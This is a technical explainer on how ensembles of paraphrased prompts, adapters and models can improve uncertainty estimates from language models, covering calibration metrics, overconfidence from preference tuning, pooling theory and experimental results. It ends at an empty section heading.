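# Ensembles of prompts, adapters and models for better uncertainty estimates from language models

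## Confidence, calibration and the overconfidence of preference-tuned models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several predictors into one prediction. With large language models, the members can be different wordings of one question, different sets of worked examples, different small add-ons to one model's weights, or different models. People build ensembles to improve accuracy and to get probabilities that a user can act on, because chat models tend to attach more confidence to their answers than the accuracy of those answers warrants.

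A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when that difference is positive. Most of a language model's overconfidence appears after the first stage of training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict text, which gives a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual form of instruction tuning, then trains it on example requests with good responses. Preference tuning trains it further towards outputs that people prefer, or that a reward model trained to imitate their judgements scores highly, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). "Post-training" is all training after the base model.

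### Three ways to read a confidence

A language model has no single built-in measure of its confidence in an answer, so researchers derive one in different ways. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into four classes. One inspects the network's internal workings, and the other three use its outputs.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer token. On a multiple-choice question, the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D serve as confidences. A variant, P(True), puts a proposed answer in the prompt, asks whether it is correct and takes the probability of the token "true". Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of one answer is split between wordings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of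 France is Paris". *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which reflects confidence in the wording as well as in the fact.

Measuring agreement between repeated samples avoids this problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw many random answers to the same question, use a second model to reduce each one to a short form, and take the share of answers with the most common short form as the confidence. If seven answers in ten reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. The last option is to ask the model for its confidence, either as a percentage or as a word on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

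Some interfaces return only text, so token probabilities and P(True) are unavailable, but agreement between sampled answers and the model's stated confidence can still be used. Measuring agreement takes one call per sample, and ten samples measure it only in steps of ten percentage points. Stated confidence takes little extra computation, but it is also generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

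### Scoring a confidence

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence $f_i$ and its outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

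$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It grows without limit as that probability nears zero, so one wrong answer given with near certainty can outweigh many hesitant ones. AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, with ties counting half. Random scores would give 0.5.

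Here are twenty invented answers in three confidence bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.0750 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.1125 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.1375 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.325. Average confidence is 0.875 and accuracy is 0.55, so overconfidence is also 0.325, as it must be when every bin errs in the same direction. The nine wrong and eleven right answers form 99 pairs. The wrong answer has lower confidence in 64 pairs and ties in 26, which gives an AUROC of 77/99, or 0.78, with ties counted as half. The score therefore separates right from wrong answers fairly well, even though it overstates accuracy by 32.5 percentage points on average.

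Relabelling the bins 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 reduces ECE to zero. AUROC stays at 0.78 because the order of the answers has not changed. The Brier score falls from 0.32 to 0.18, and log loss (treating "this answer is right" as the event) falls from 0.91 to 0.54, since both depend on calibration as well as ranking. Giving all twenty answers a confidence of 0.55 also reduces ECE to zero, but AUROC is then 0.5, and a user cannot use the score to decide which answers to check.

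### From base model to tuned model

Later papers credit OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) with the observation that tuning harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for instance, cites it for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The size of the problem already varied a great deal between models in 2023. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right 55% of the time.

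Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, did the tuning themselves, so they could examine each stage separately. They trained the base model LLaMA-7B for three epochs on either the Alpaca instruction set, which a GPT model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, or the OpenAssistant set, which volunteers wrote. They then measured ECE on next-token prediction, on recall of facts from Wikipedia text, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, especially with longer training and with the synthetic Alpaca data. Training only a LoRA adapter (a small set of low-rank weight changes on top of the frozen model) worsened calibration less, and extra epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model did not significantly worsen calibration further.

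That last null result may be due to the adapter rather than to RLHF. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF through a LoRA adapter to save computation, and their experiments had just shown that LoRA limits changes in calibration.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the same bare prompt as the base model and once with the prompt inside the chat template, which marks user and assistant turns. This separates the effect of the tuned weights from the effect of the chat format.

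| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template (%) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, bare prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
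| Average | 68.1 → 72.9 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On average, post-training adds 13.1 points of ECE and the template adds another 2.7, so the change in weights accounts for about five sixths of the increase. Accuracy improves in all six pairs. Within each family, the larger model loses less calibration than the smaller one. The results vary widely, from Llama 3.1 70B, which is still usable as it stands, to Gemma 3 4B, which puts nearly all its probability on answers that are wrong four times in ten.

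Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering the probabilities of all four options, but the largest values do not fit that description. A model that put all its probability on one option and was right 58% of the time would score about 0.21 on the four-option measure, and 0.42 if only the chosen option counted. The value for Gemma 3 4B is 0.42, so these look like ordinary top-answer figures. This matters when comparing them with other figures, but the comparison of base with tuned models holds either way.

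Tuned models were also worse calibrated than base models under other measures of confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option in turn, average ECE under P(True) was 0.10 for base models and 0.29 for tuned models in the chat template. For stated percentages, the figures were 0.39 and 0.61, so base models were poorly calibrated there too.

### Which stage is to blame

Both studies find that tuned models are overconfident. However, the 2026 study compares models only at the start and end of tuning, and studies that examine each stage have produced conflicting results.

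Like Zhu and colleagues, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) attributes miscalibration to SFT. It found that label smoothing, which leaves a little of the target probability for other tokens, could lower ECE for every combination of model and instruction dataset tested, with minimal loss of accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on identical data. SFT gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning left ECE at 0.135 and AUROC at 0.809, compared with an AUROC of 0.806 before training, and DPO gave similar results. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT was apparently repairing earlier damage.

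These findings conflict less than they seem to. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the training data covered the same seven benchmark tasks as the test, and minimising log loss on a task should produce calibrated answers on that task. The studies that blame SFT trained their models on general instruction data and tested them on something else, and the multilingual paper offers that mismatch as part of its explanation. SFT probably improves calibration on questions that resemble its training data and harms it elsewhere, and a typical chat model answers many questions that its instruction data never covered.

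Huang and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how post-training changes confidence, because they followed one model through every stage. Tülu 3 is an openly documented post-training recipe on Llama 3.1 8B, with public checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. On 22,267 factual questions, they counted 63 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more for the base model, 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after the final stage. Some of this growth came from the model giving more high-confidence answers overall, since confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% of questions to 24.6%. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from about 4% to 8%, then 12%, then 13%. The base model was about as reliable as its confidence implied, and every later stage worsened its calibration, SFT and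 DPO by similar amounts.

The rest of that paper calls for caution, and its headline ECE values deserve little weight, because its results are inconsistent. Different tables give the number of confident errors for the Mistral-7B base model as 97, 63 and 186, and accuracy falls after tuning in one table but rises in another.

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, calibration may depend on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning had poor calibration before it began to reason but the most useful confidence signal once it had finished.

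### Why tuning raises confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues give the best account of why base models are calibrated. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from its top answers would lower its log loss. Pretraining minimises log loss over an enormous amount of text, so it should already have made this easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning breaks that condition, and they found that it breaks calibration, as does instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. Training for reward removes the pressure towards calibration, because the reward does not penalise a probability for being too high.

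Reward models may even encourage overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and appended a random confidence score to each response. When the two responses differed only in their scores, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, even when the response was bad. Training a model on such a reward teaches it to state high confidence.

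The preference is clear, but its effect on ECE is much less clear. Leng and colleagues write that standard RLHF worsened calibration relative to the SFT model, yet in their results for Llama3-8B, ECE was lower after RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons. When the model reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 after RLHF while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If a model states high confidence on almost every question, answering more of them correctly narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, even if the model is no better at judging which of its answers are right. *Know When You're Wrong* reports the same effect, which is a reason to read AUROC alongside ECE.

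Benchmark scoring also encourages overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who want high accuracy are always better off with a model that guesses. It also attributes overconfidence to sycophancy, the tendency of RLHF models to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found evidence against this second explanation when they showed models the same answer either as the assistant's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the assistant's version, by 16 points under P(True) and 27 points on the verbal scale, whereas sycophancy would predict the reverse. The researchers call this ownership bias and found it in GPT-5.2 as well as in the open models. Moving the answer into the user's message cut average ECE under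 P(True) from 0.29 to 0.19, a large gain for a formatting change, but tuned models were still at about twice the base models' 0.10.

### Where ensemble members come from

Asking a model the same question again often produces too little variation. When Huang and colleagues resampled tuned models' confident errors ten times each, 68% of the errors recurred as the same wrong name. Ensembles therefore vary something else between predictions, usually the prompt's wording, the worked examples before the question and their order, the LoRA adapter, or the whole model. Rewording the prompt is easiest, followed by changing the examples, and both work through any interface, including one that returns only text. LoRA adapters, trained separately on one shared model, require access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Whole models from different developers differ the most, but some may not expose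 token probabilities, in which case the ensemble has to use agreement between answers or the models' stated numerical confidence.

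## What averaging predictions can and cannot correct

An ensemble needs a rule for turning its members' predictions into one. Suppose $M$ members each assign a probability $p_m(y)$ to every possible answer $y$. The linear pool is the arithmetic mean of these probabilities:

$$\bar p(y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y)$$

The logarithmic pool is their geometric mean, divided by a constant $Z$ so that the results sum to one:

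$$\tilde p(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y)^{1/M},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\prod_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y)^{1/M}$$

For neural networks, the logarithmic pool amounts to averaging the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace the use of the linear pool for combining experts' opinions back to at least 1961. If all members of an ensemble give the same probabilities, both pools return them unchanged, so an ensemble of copies of one overconfident model is exactly as overconfident as the model alone.

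Three hypothetical ensembles, each with three members, answer a long series of two-option questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each member gives option A a probability that stays the same across questions, and A is right 70% of the time.

| Ensemble | Members' probabilities for A | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Members' average log loss | Best member's log loss | Linear pool's log loss | Logarithmic pool's log loss |
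|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Wide | 0.95, 0.70, 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

### The gain in log loss

In every row the linear pool has a lower log loss than its members have on average, and this would be true of any other numbers as well. The negative logarithm is a convex function, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never dips below the curve. Jensen's inequality for convex functions then gives, for the correct answer $y^*$,

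$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m(y^*)\Bigr)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}-\log p_m(y^*)$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal only when all members give the correct answer the same probability. The inequality holds on each question, and therefore on any set of questions, whether or not the members are accurate or independent. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) applies it to ensembles of neural networks.

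The guarantee compares the pool with the average member, so the best member can still do better than the pool. In the close ensemble, the member that predicts 0.85 has a log loss of 0.68 against the pool's 0.76, so anyone who knew which member was best should use it alone. Identifying the best member takes labelled questions, and without them pooling at least protects against picking a bad one.

Spread is the gain from pooling, which is the members' average log loss minus the log loss of their pool. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) calls this quantity the "Jensen gap" and uses it to measure diversity. The paper found that, on image classifiers, it correlates closely with more familiar measures, such as the average correlation between members' predictions.

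For the linear pool, the spread on a question depends on which answer is correct. For the logarithmic pool it does not. Taking the negative logarithm of the formula for $\tilde p$ gives

$$-\log\tilde p(y)=\log Z+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}-\log p_m(y)$$

so the pool's loss is below the members' average by $-\log Z$ whichever answer turns out to be right. The same quantity is a measure of disagreement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ measures how far a distribution $q$ departs from $p$, and is zero only when they are identical. Averaging the divergence from the pool to each member gives

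$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}D(\tilde p\,\|\,p_m)=\sum_{y}\tilde p(y)\Bigl[\log\tilde p(y)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\log p_m(y)\Bigr]=-\log Z$$

because the bracket equals $-\log Z$ for every $y$. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, prefer this form of spread for that reason: it needs only the predictions, so one can compute it on a question whose answer nobody knows. In the example it comes to 0.01 for the close ensemble, 0.14 for the wide one and 0.37 for the split one.

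*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) derives this result as one case of a general rule. The pool's loss equals the members' average loss minus a term for their disagreement, provided that the pooling method suits the loss. The oldest case, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994, pairs squared error with the arithmetic mean. Abe and colleagues give the version for the Brier score over all answer options, where the gain from linear pooling equals the variance of the members' probabilities.

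An ensemble with a larger spread is not necessarily better. Under linear pooling, the split ensemble has a spread of 0.41 and the wide one 0.15, but both pools have a log loss of 0.61 because the split ensemble's members are individually worse. Wood and colleagues argue against maximising diversity because extra disagreement lowers the pool's loss only if the members stay as good as they were.

### The fall in confidence

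A lower log loss does not show whether confidence has moved towards accuracy. The confidence of the linear pool obeys an inequality of its own:

$$\max_{y}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m(y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\max_{y}p_m(y)$$

An ensemble's top probability after averaging is at most the average of its members' top probabilities, because each member's probability for the ensemble's top answer is at most that member's own top probability. The two are equal when all members favour the same answer, no matter how much their probabilities for it differ.

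Now write $c$ for average confidence and $a$ for accuracy, with bars for averages over the members. The pool's confidence minus its accuracy is

$$c_{\text{pool}}-a_{\text{pool}}=(\bar c-\bar a)-(\bar c-c_{\text{pool}})-(a_{\text{pool}}-\bar a)$$

The first bracket is the members' average overconfidence, the second is the fall in confidence, and the third is the gain in accuracy. Confidence falls only when some members favour different answers, so linear pooling can reduce overconfidence below the members' average only through such disagreement or through higher accuracy.

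| Ensemble | Members' average confidence | Pool's confidence | Members' average accuracy | Pool's accuracy | Members' average overconfidence | Pool's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wide | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Split | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0 |

The close ensemble stays overconfident by 20 percentage points because all three members choose A. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a pool of overconfident human forecasters can also stay overconfident when its members differ little. In the wide ensemble, the member that gives A 0.45 gives B 0.55, so it answers B and is right only 30% of the time. The ensemble's average still favors A, so most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, and confidence falls by only about three points.

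With more than two options, 0.45 could still be that member's highest probability. All three members would then answer A, and their average confidence would be 0.70 even before pooling. The pool would still be calibrated, but only because one member's confidence is 25 points too high and another's is 25 points too low, so the errors cancel out.

The split ensemble is closest to what pooling has to achieve with preference-tuned models, which can each be nearly certain of their answers. When members are nearly certain, a linear pool's confidence is close to the share of them that choose the winning option, so the pool is calibrated only if that share matches how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the tuned Gemma 3 4B was right on 58% of questions. If accuracy stayed the same, the winning option would have to attract only about 58% of members on average for pooling alone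 to close the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Disagreement can also lower confidence without raising accuracy. Wood and colleagues prove that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the benefit of combining members depends on which answer is correct. If A were right 30% of the time instead of 70%, the split ensemble would make the same predictions with the same 0.70 confidence, but the pool would be right on 30% of questions, while its members would average 43%. The pool would be overconfident by 40 percentage points, because two of its three members give A, which would usually be wrong.

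Linear pooling lowers confidence whether or not it was too high. Suppose that every member's average confidence equals its accuracy, so that the first bracket in the identity is zero. If the pool's confidence also equals its accuracy, its accuracy must fall by as much as its confidence, so the pool cannot be more accurate than its average member. Wu and Gales (2021) prove this in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* and conclude that an ensemble of calibrated members that improves accuracy must be underconfident. They observed this underconfidence with image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

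Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found greater harm to calibration when the members were already underconfident. They trained their networks on blends of two images with labels blended to match, which tends to make predictions less confident. On CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 0.049 for single models to 0.091 for an ensemble whose members differed only in which units were randomly switched off.

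Rahaman and Thiery also quantify the effect of disagreement for two-option questions. Their score is the Brier score minus $p(1-p)$, the value the Brier score would have if the probabilities were right, and it is positive for overconfident predictions. Linear pooling lowers this score below the members' average by the mean squared difference between members, over all ordered pairs, including each member with itself. The reduction is 0.003 for the close ensemble, 0.083 for the wide one and 0.25 for the split one. Differences in confidence therefore lower the score a little even when all members choose the same answer, but the close ensemble gains almost nothing by either measure.

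The logarithmic pool can be more confident than its members are on average. In the close ensemble it gives A a probability of 0.91, slightly above the members' average of 0.90, and in the split ensemble it gives 0.82 where the linear pool gives 0.70. The linear pool is more cautious in all three ensembles, which helps when the members are overconfident.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

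How much the members disagree depends on where their errors come from. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, use a decomposition that makes this precise. They developed it for repeated answers from one model to numerical questions, and it extends to the members of any ensemble. Write the error of member $m$ on question $j$ as

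$$e_{jm}=\mu+s_j+u_{jm}$$

The overall bias $\mu$ is the same on every question. The item-level error $s_j$ varies from question to question but is the same for all members, and it averages zero over questions. The residual $u_{jm}$ belongs to one member on one question and averages zero on each question. Any error that only one member makes goes into the residual. The mean error of $N$ members on question $j$ is then

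$$\bar e_j=\mu+s_j+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}u_{jm}$$

Averaging does not change the bias $\mu$ or the item-level error $s_j$. If $A$ is the variance of $s_j$ over questions, $B$ is the variance of the residuals, and the residuals are independent, the expected squared error of an average over $N$ members is $\mu^2+A+B/N$. Adding members reduces only the last term.

For probabilities, a member's error is the difference between the probability it gives an option and the probability the evidence justifies. The linear pool averages these errors, so the same algebra applies. A general tendency to overstate the favoured answer acts like $\mu$, and a factual error that all members share on one question acts like $s_j$. Rewording the question might change $u_{jm}$, but it will not supply a fact that the model never learned. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, disagreement between members cannot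 reveal the errors they all share either.

The two kinds of shared error need different corrections. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a linear correction on questions with known answers, which removed the overall bias but not the item-level error. A correction with one or two fitted numbers can undo a general tendency to exaggerate, but it does not identify the questions that all the members get wrong.

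The correlation between two members' errors over questions is $\rho=A/(A+B)$, the share of the error variance that they have in common. Leaving the bias aside, a single member's error has variance $\sigma^2=A+B$, and the mean of $N$ members has variance

$$A+\frac{B}{N}=\sigma^2\Bigl(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\Bigr)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

The mean of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent members would have variance $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members:

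$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Fortuna and Bertalanič credit the formula to 1965 work on survey sampling. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) made the general point that a set of dependent forecasts or other estimates carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones.

| Correlation $\rho$ | $N_{\text{eff}}$ for 5 members | $N_{\text{eff}}$ for 30 members | Limit for very many members |
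|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 3.09 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

An ensemble's effective number of members cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between members, however many members it has. At a correlation of 0.6, going from 5 to 30 members raises the effective number by only 0.16. Five members with a correlation of 0.3 have a higher effective number than thirty with a correlation of 0.6, so making members differ usually helps more than adding more of the same kind.

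Asking one model the same question repeatedly is close to the worst case for averaging. Fortuna and Bertalanič had 15 open-weight models answer questions about quantities that can only be estimated, and measured errors in orders of magnitude. Given the question, the answers behaved like independent draws, but with a median $\rho$ of 0.906, combining thirty of them reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Independently sampled answers still have correlated errors because they share the model's bias on each question.

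A low correlation can also be misleading. Replacing a good member with an erratic one increases the residual variance $B$, which lowers $\rho$ and raises the effective number. But the item-level variance $A$ stays the same, and the pool gets worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore credit a change with reducing item-level error only when $A$ falls and the combined answer improves.

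## Averaging over paraphrased questions

Repeated samples of a model's answer to one question share most of their error. The simplest alternative is to build the ensemble from paraphrases of the question. All the paraphrases have the same correct answer, so if the model's answers differ in substance, at least one is wrong.

### The procedure

A language model usually writes the paraphrases. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from questions such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and added versions such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?". *Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) generally used a separate instance of the answering model to write them. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write 20 versions of each instruction at once.

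The paraphrases must keep the meaning of the original question, and these researchers mostly rely on instructions to the model that writes them. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed instructions. The new question must have the same answer, a yes/no question must stay one, medical terms must stay correct, and multiple-choice options must appear unchanged and in the same order. Instructions do not guarantee that the meaning is kept, so a second model could compare each paraphrase with the original, or a person could read a sample.

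The model then answers each paraphrase separately, and we have to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose six wordings of the Balfour question return "Henry Campbell-Bannerman" twice, "Campbell-Bannerman" twice and "H. H. Asquith" twice. If the strings must match exactly, each answer gets a third of the votes. If the two forms of the correct name count as one answer, it gets two thirds.

Whether paraphrasing helps can depend on how answers are matched. Cox and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied. Moving from one wording to six left AUROC at about 0.54 when every distinct string counted as a separate answer, but raised it from 0.611 to 0.633 when answers with the same meaning counted as one.

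The last step is to average. If the interface returns only text, the confidence is the share of paraphrases that produced the leading answer. If it returns probabilities, the linear pool applies directly. Cox and colleagues define a model's distribution over the meaning $c$ of a question as the mean of its distributions over the $m$ wordings $t_i$:

$$Q(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}Q(t_i)$$

The paper uses a theorem from ergodic theory to show that an average over sampled wordings approaches this mean. Ordinary random sampling would give the same result. The mean gives every wording equal weight, including awkward ones that few people would use.

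### Why wording matters more after tuning

A language model learns to predict text from particular sequences of words, so it can answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Cox and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the wording and suggest that post-training adds to it.

An example shows how tuning could do this without changing the model's knowledge. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B. In the base model, A's logit is 0.2 higher than B's on one wording and 0.2 lower on another, so the probabilities of A are 55% and 45%. If tuning multiplies the logits by ten, the probabilities become 88% and 12%. The average over the two wordings is 50% in both cases, but a single query gives 55% confidence from the base model and 88% from the tuned one. Resampling the same wording gives 88% again, while rewording the question reveals the disagreement that linear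 pooling needs to lower the confidence.

Cox and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from how the question is worded. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its RLHF-tuned chat version. With two wordings and six samples of each, 16.7% of the variation would fall between wordings by chance alone. On TriviaQA, the share was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model. On Natural Questions, it was 25.5% and 32.1%. Wording therefore affected both models, the chat model somewhat more. Cox and colleagues interpret this share as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge.

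### Results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

In their main experiment, Cox and colleagues took the first 1,000 validation questions from each dataset and collected 6 or 12 answers per question, divided in different ways between paraphrases and repeats. They ran every setting five times, and GPT-3.5 judged whether answers were correct. To score uncertainty, they turned each answer into a vector, with similar answers close together, and summed the variance over all dimensions. A high score means the answers are scattered.

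The table gives the AUROC of this score with 12 answers per question. "3 × 4" means three paraphrases with four samples each.

| Paraphrases × samples | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 base, TriviaQA | Llama 2 chat, TriviaQA | Llama 2 base, Natural Questions | Llama 2 chat, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
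| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.779 | 0.729 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

On TriviaQA, paraphrasing raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 and the base model's only from 0.875 to 0.881. The chat model was 0.083 behind the base model with one wording, so its gain of 0.044 closed about half of that gap. On Natural Questions it gained 0.050 against a gap of 0.097, again about half. These fractions are rough because the two models do not get the same questions wrong.

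AUROC, which Cox and colleagues call "calibration", measures ranking. Their variance score is not a probability, so one cannot compute an ECE from it. The experiment shows that paraphrasing makes it easier to tell which of a chat model's answers are likely to be wrong, but not that it brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

They also compared paraphrasing with other ways to vary the input to GPT-3.5, such as adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system message, the general instructions that precede a question. Paraphrasing improved AUROC most. Varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, improved AUROC but lowered accuracy, whereas paraphrasing did not lower accuracy. However, the baseline for that comparison was a randomly chosen paraphrase asked six times, not the original question. If paraphrases are harder to answer than originals, accuracy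 would fall on both sides of the comparison, which would hide the loss.

### Dividing a fixed number of calls

With a fixed number of calls, new wordings are worth more than repeats, and a short calculation shows why. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model returns a certain answer to wording $i$. Let $V_b$ be the variance of $p_i$ between wordings, and $V_w$ the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is the variance of a single sample within a wording. With $n_p$ randomly drawn wordings and $n_s$ samples of each, the variance of the estimated share is

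$$\frac{V_b}{n_p}+\frac{V_w}{n_p n_s}$$

For a fixed total number of calls, $n_p n_s$, only the first term depends on the number of wordings, and it is smallest with one sample per wording. Suppose the model gives the answer with probability 0.9 on half of the wordings and 0.5 on the other half, so that $V_b$ is 0.04 and $V_w$ is 0.17. Twelve samples of one wording then estimate the overall share of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.23. The error falls to 0.16 with four wordings and three samples each, 0.14 with six wordings and two samples each, and 0.13 with twelve wordings and one sample each, so most of the gain comes from the first few wordings.

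The GPT-3.5 results fit this pattern. With six answers in total, using six wordings instead of one raised AUROC from 0.790 to 0.849 on TriviaQA and from 0.668 to 0.696 on Natural Questions. Six answers from six wordings did about as well as twelve from one wording, which scored 0.835 and 0.692, with about half the calls. Cox and colleagues did not try twelve wordings with one answer each. With twelve answers, four wordings with three samples each did best on TriviaQA, but they beat six wordings by only 0.010, about the size of the variation between runs.

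Repeated calls with the same wording still help estimate how much of the variation comes from wording and how much from sampling. If the interface returns probabilities for all the options of a multiple-choice question, one call per wording gives the whole distribution and $V_w$ drops out.

### Effects on calibration error

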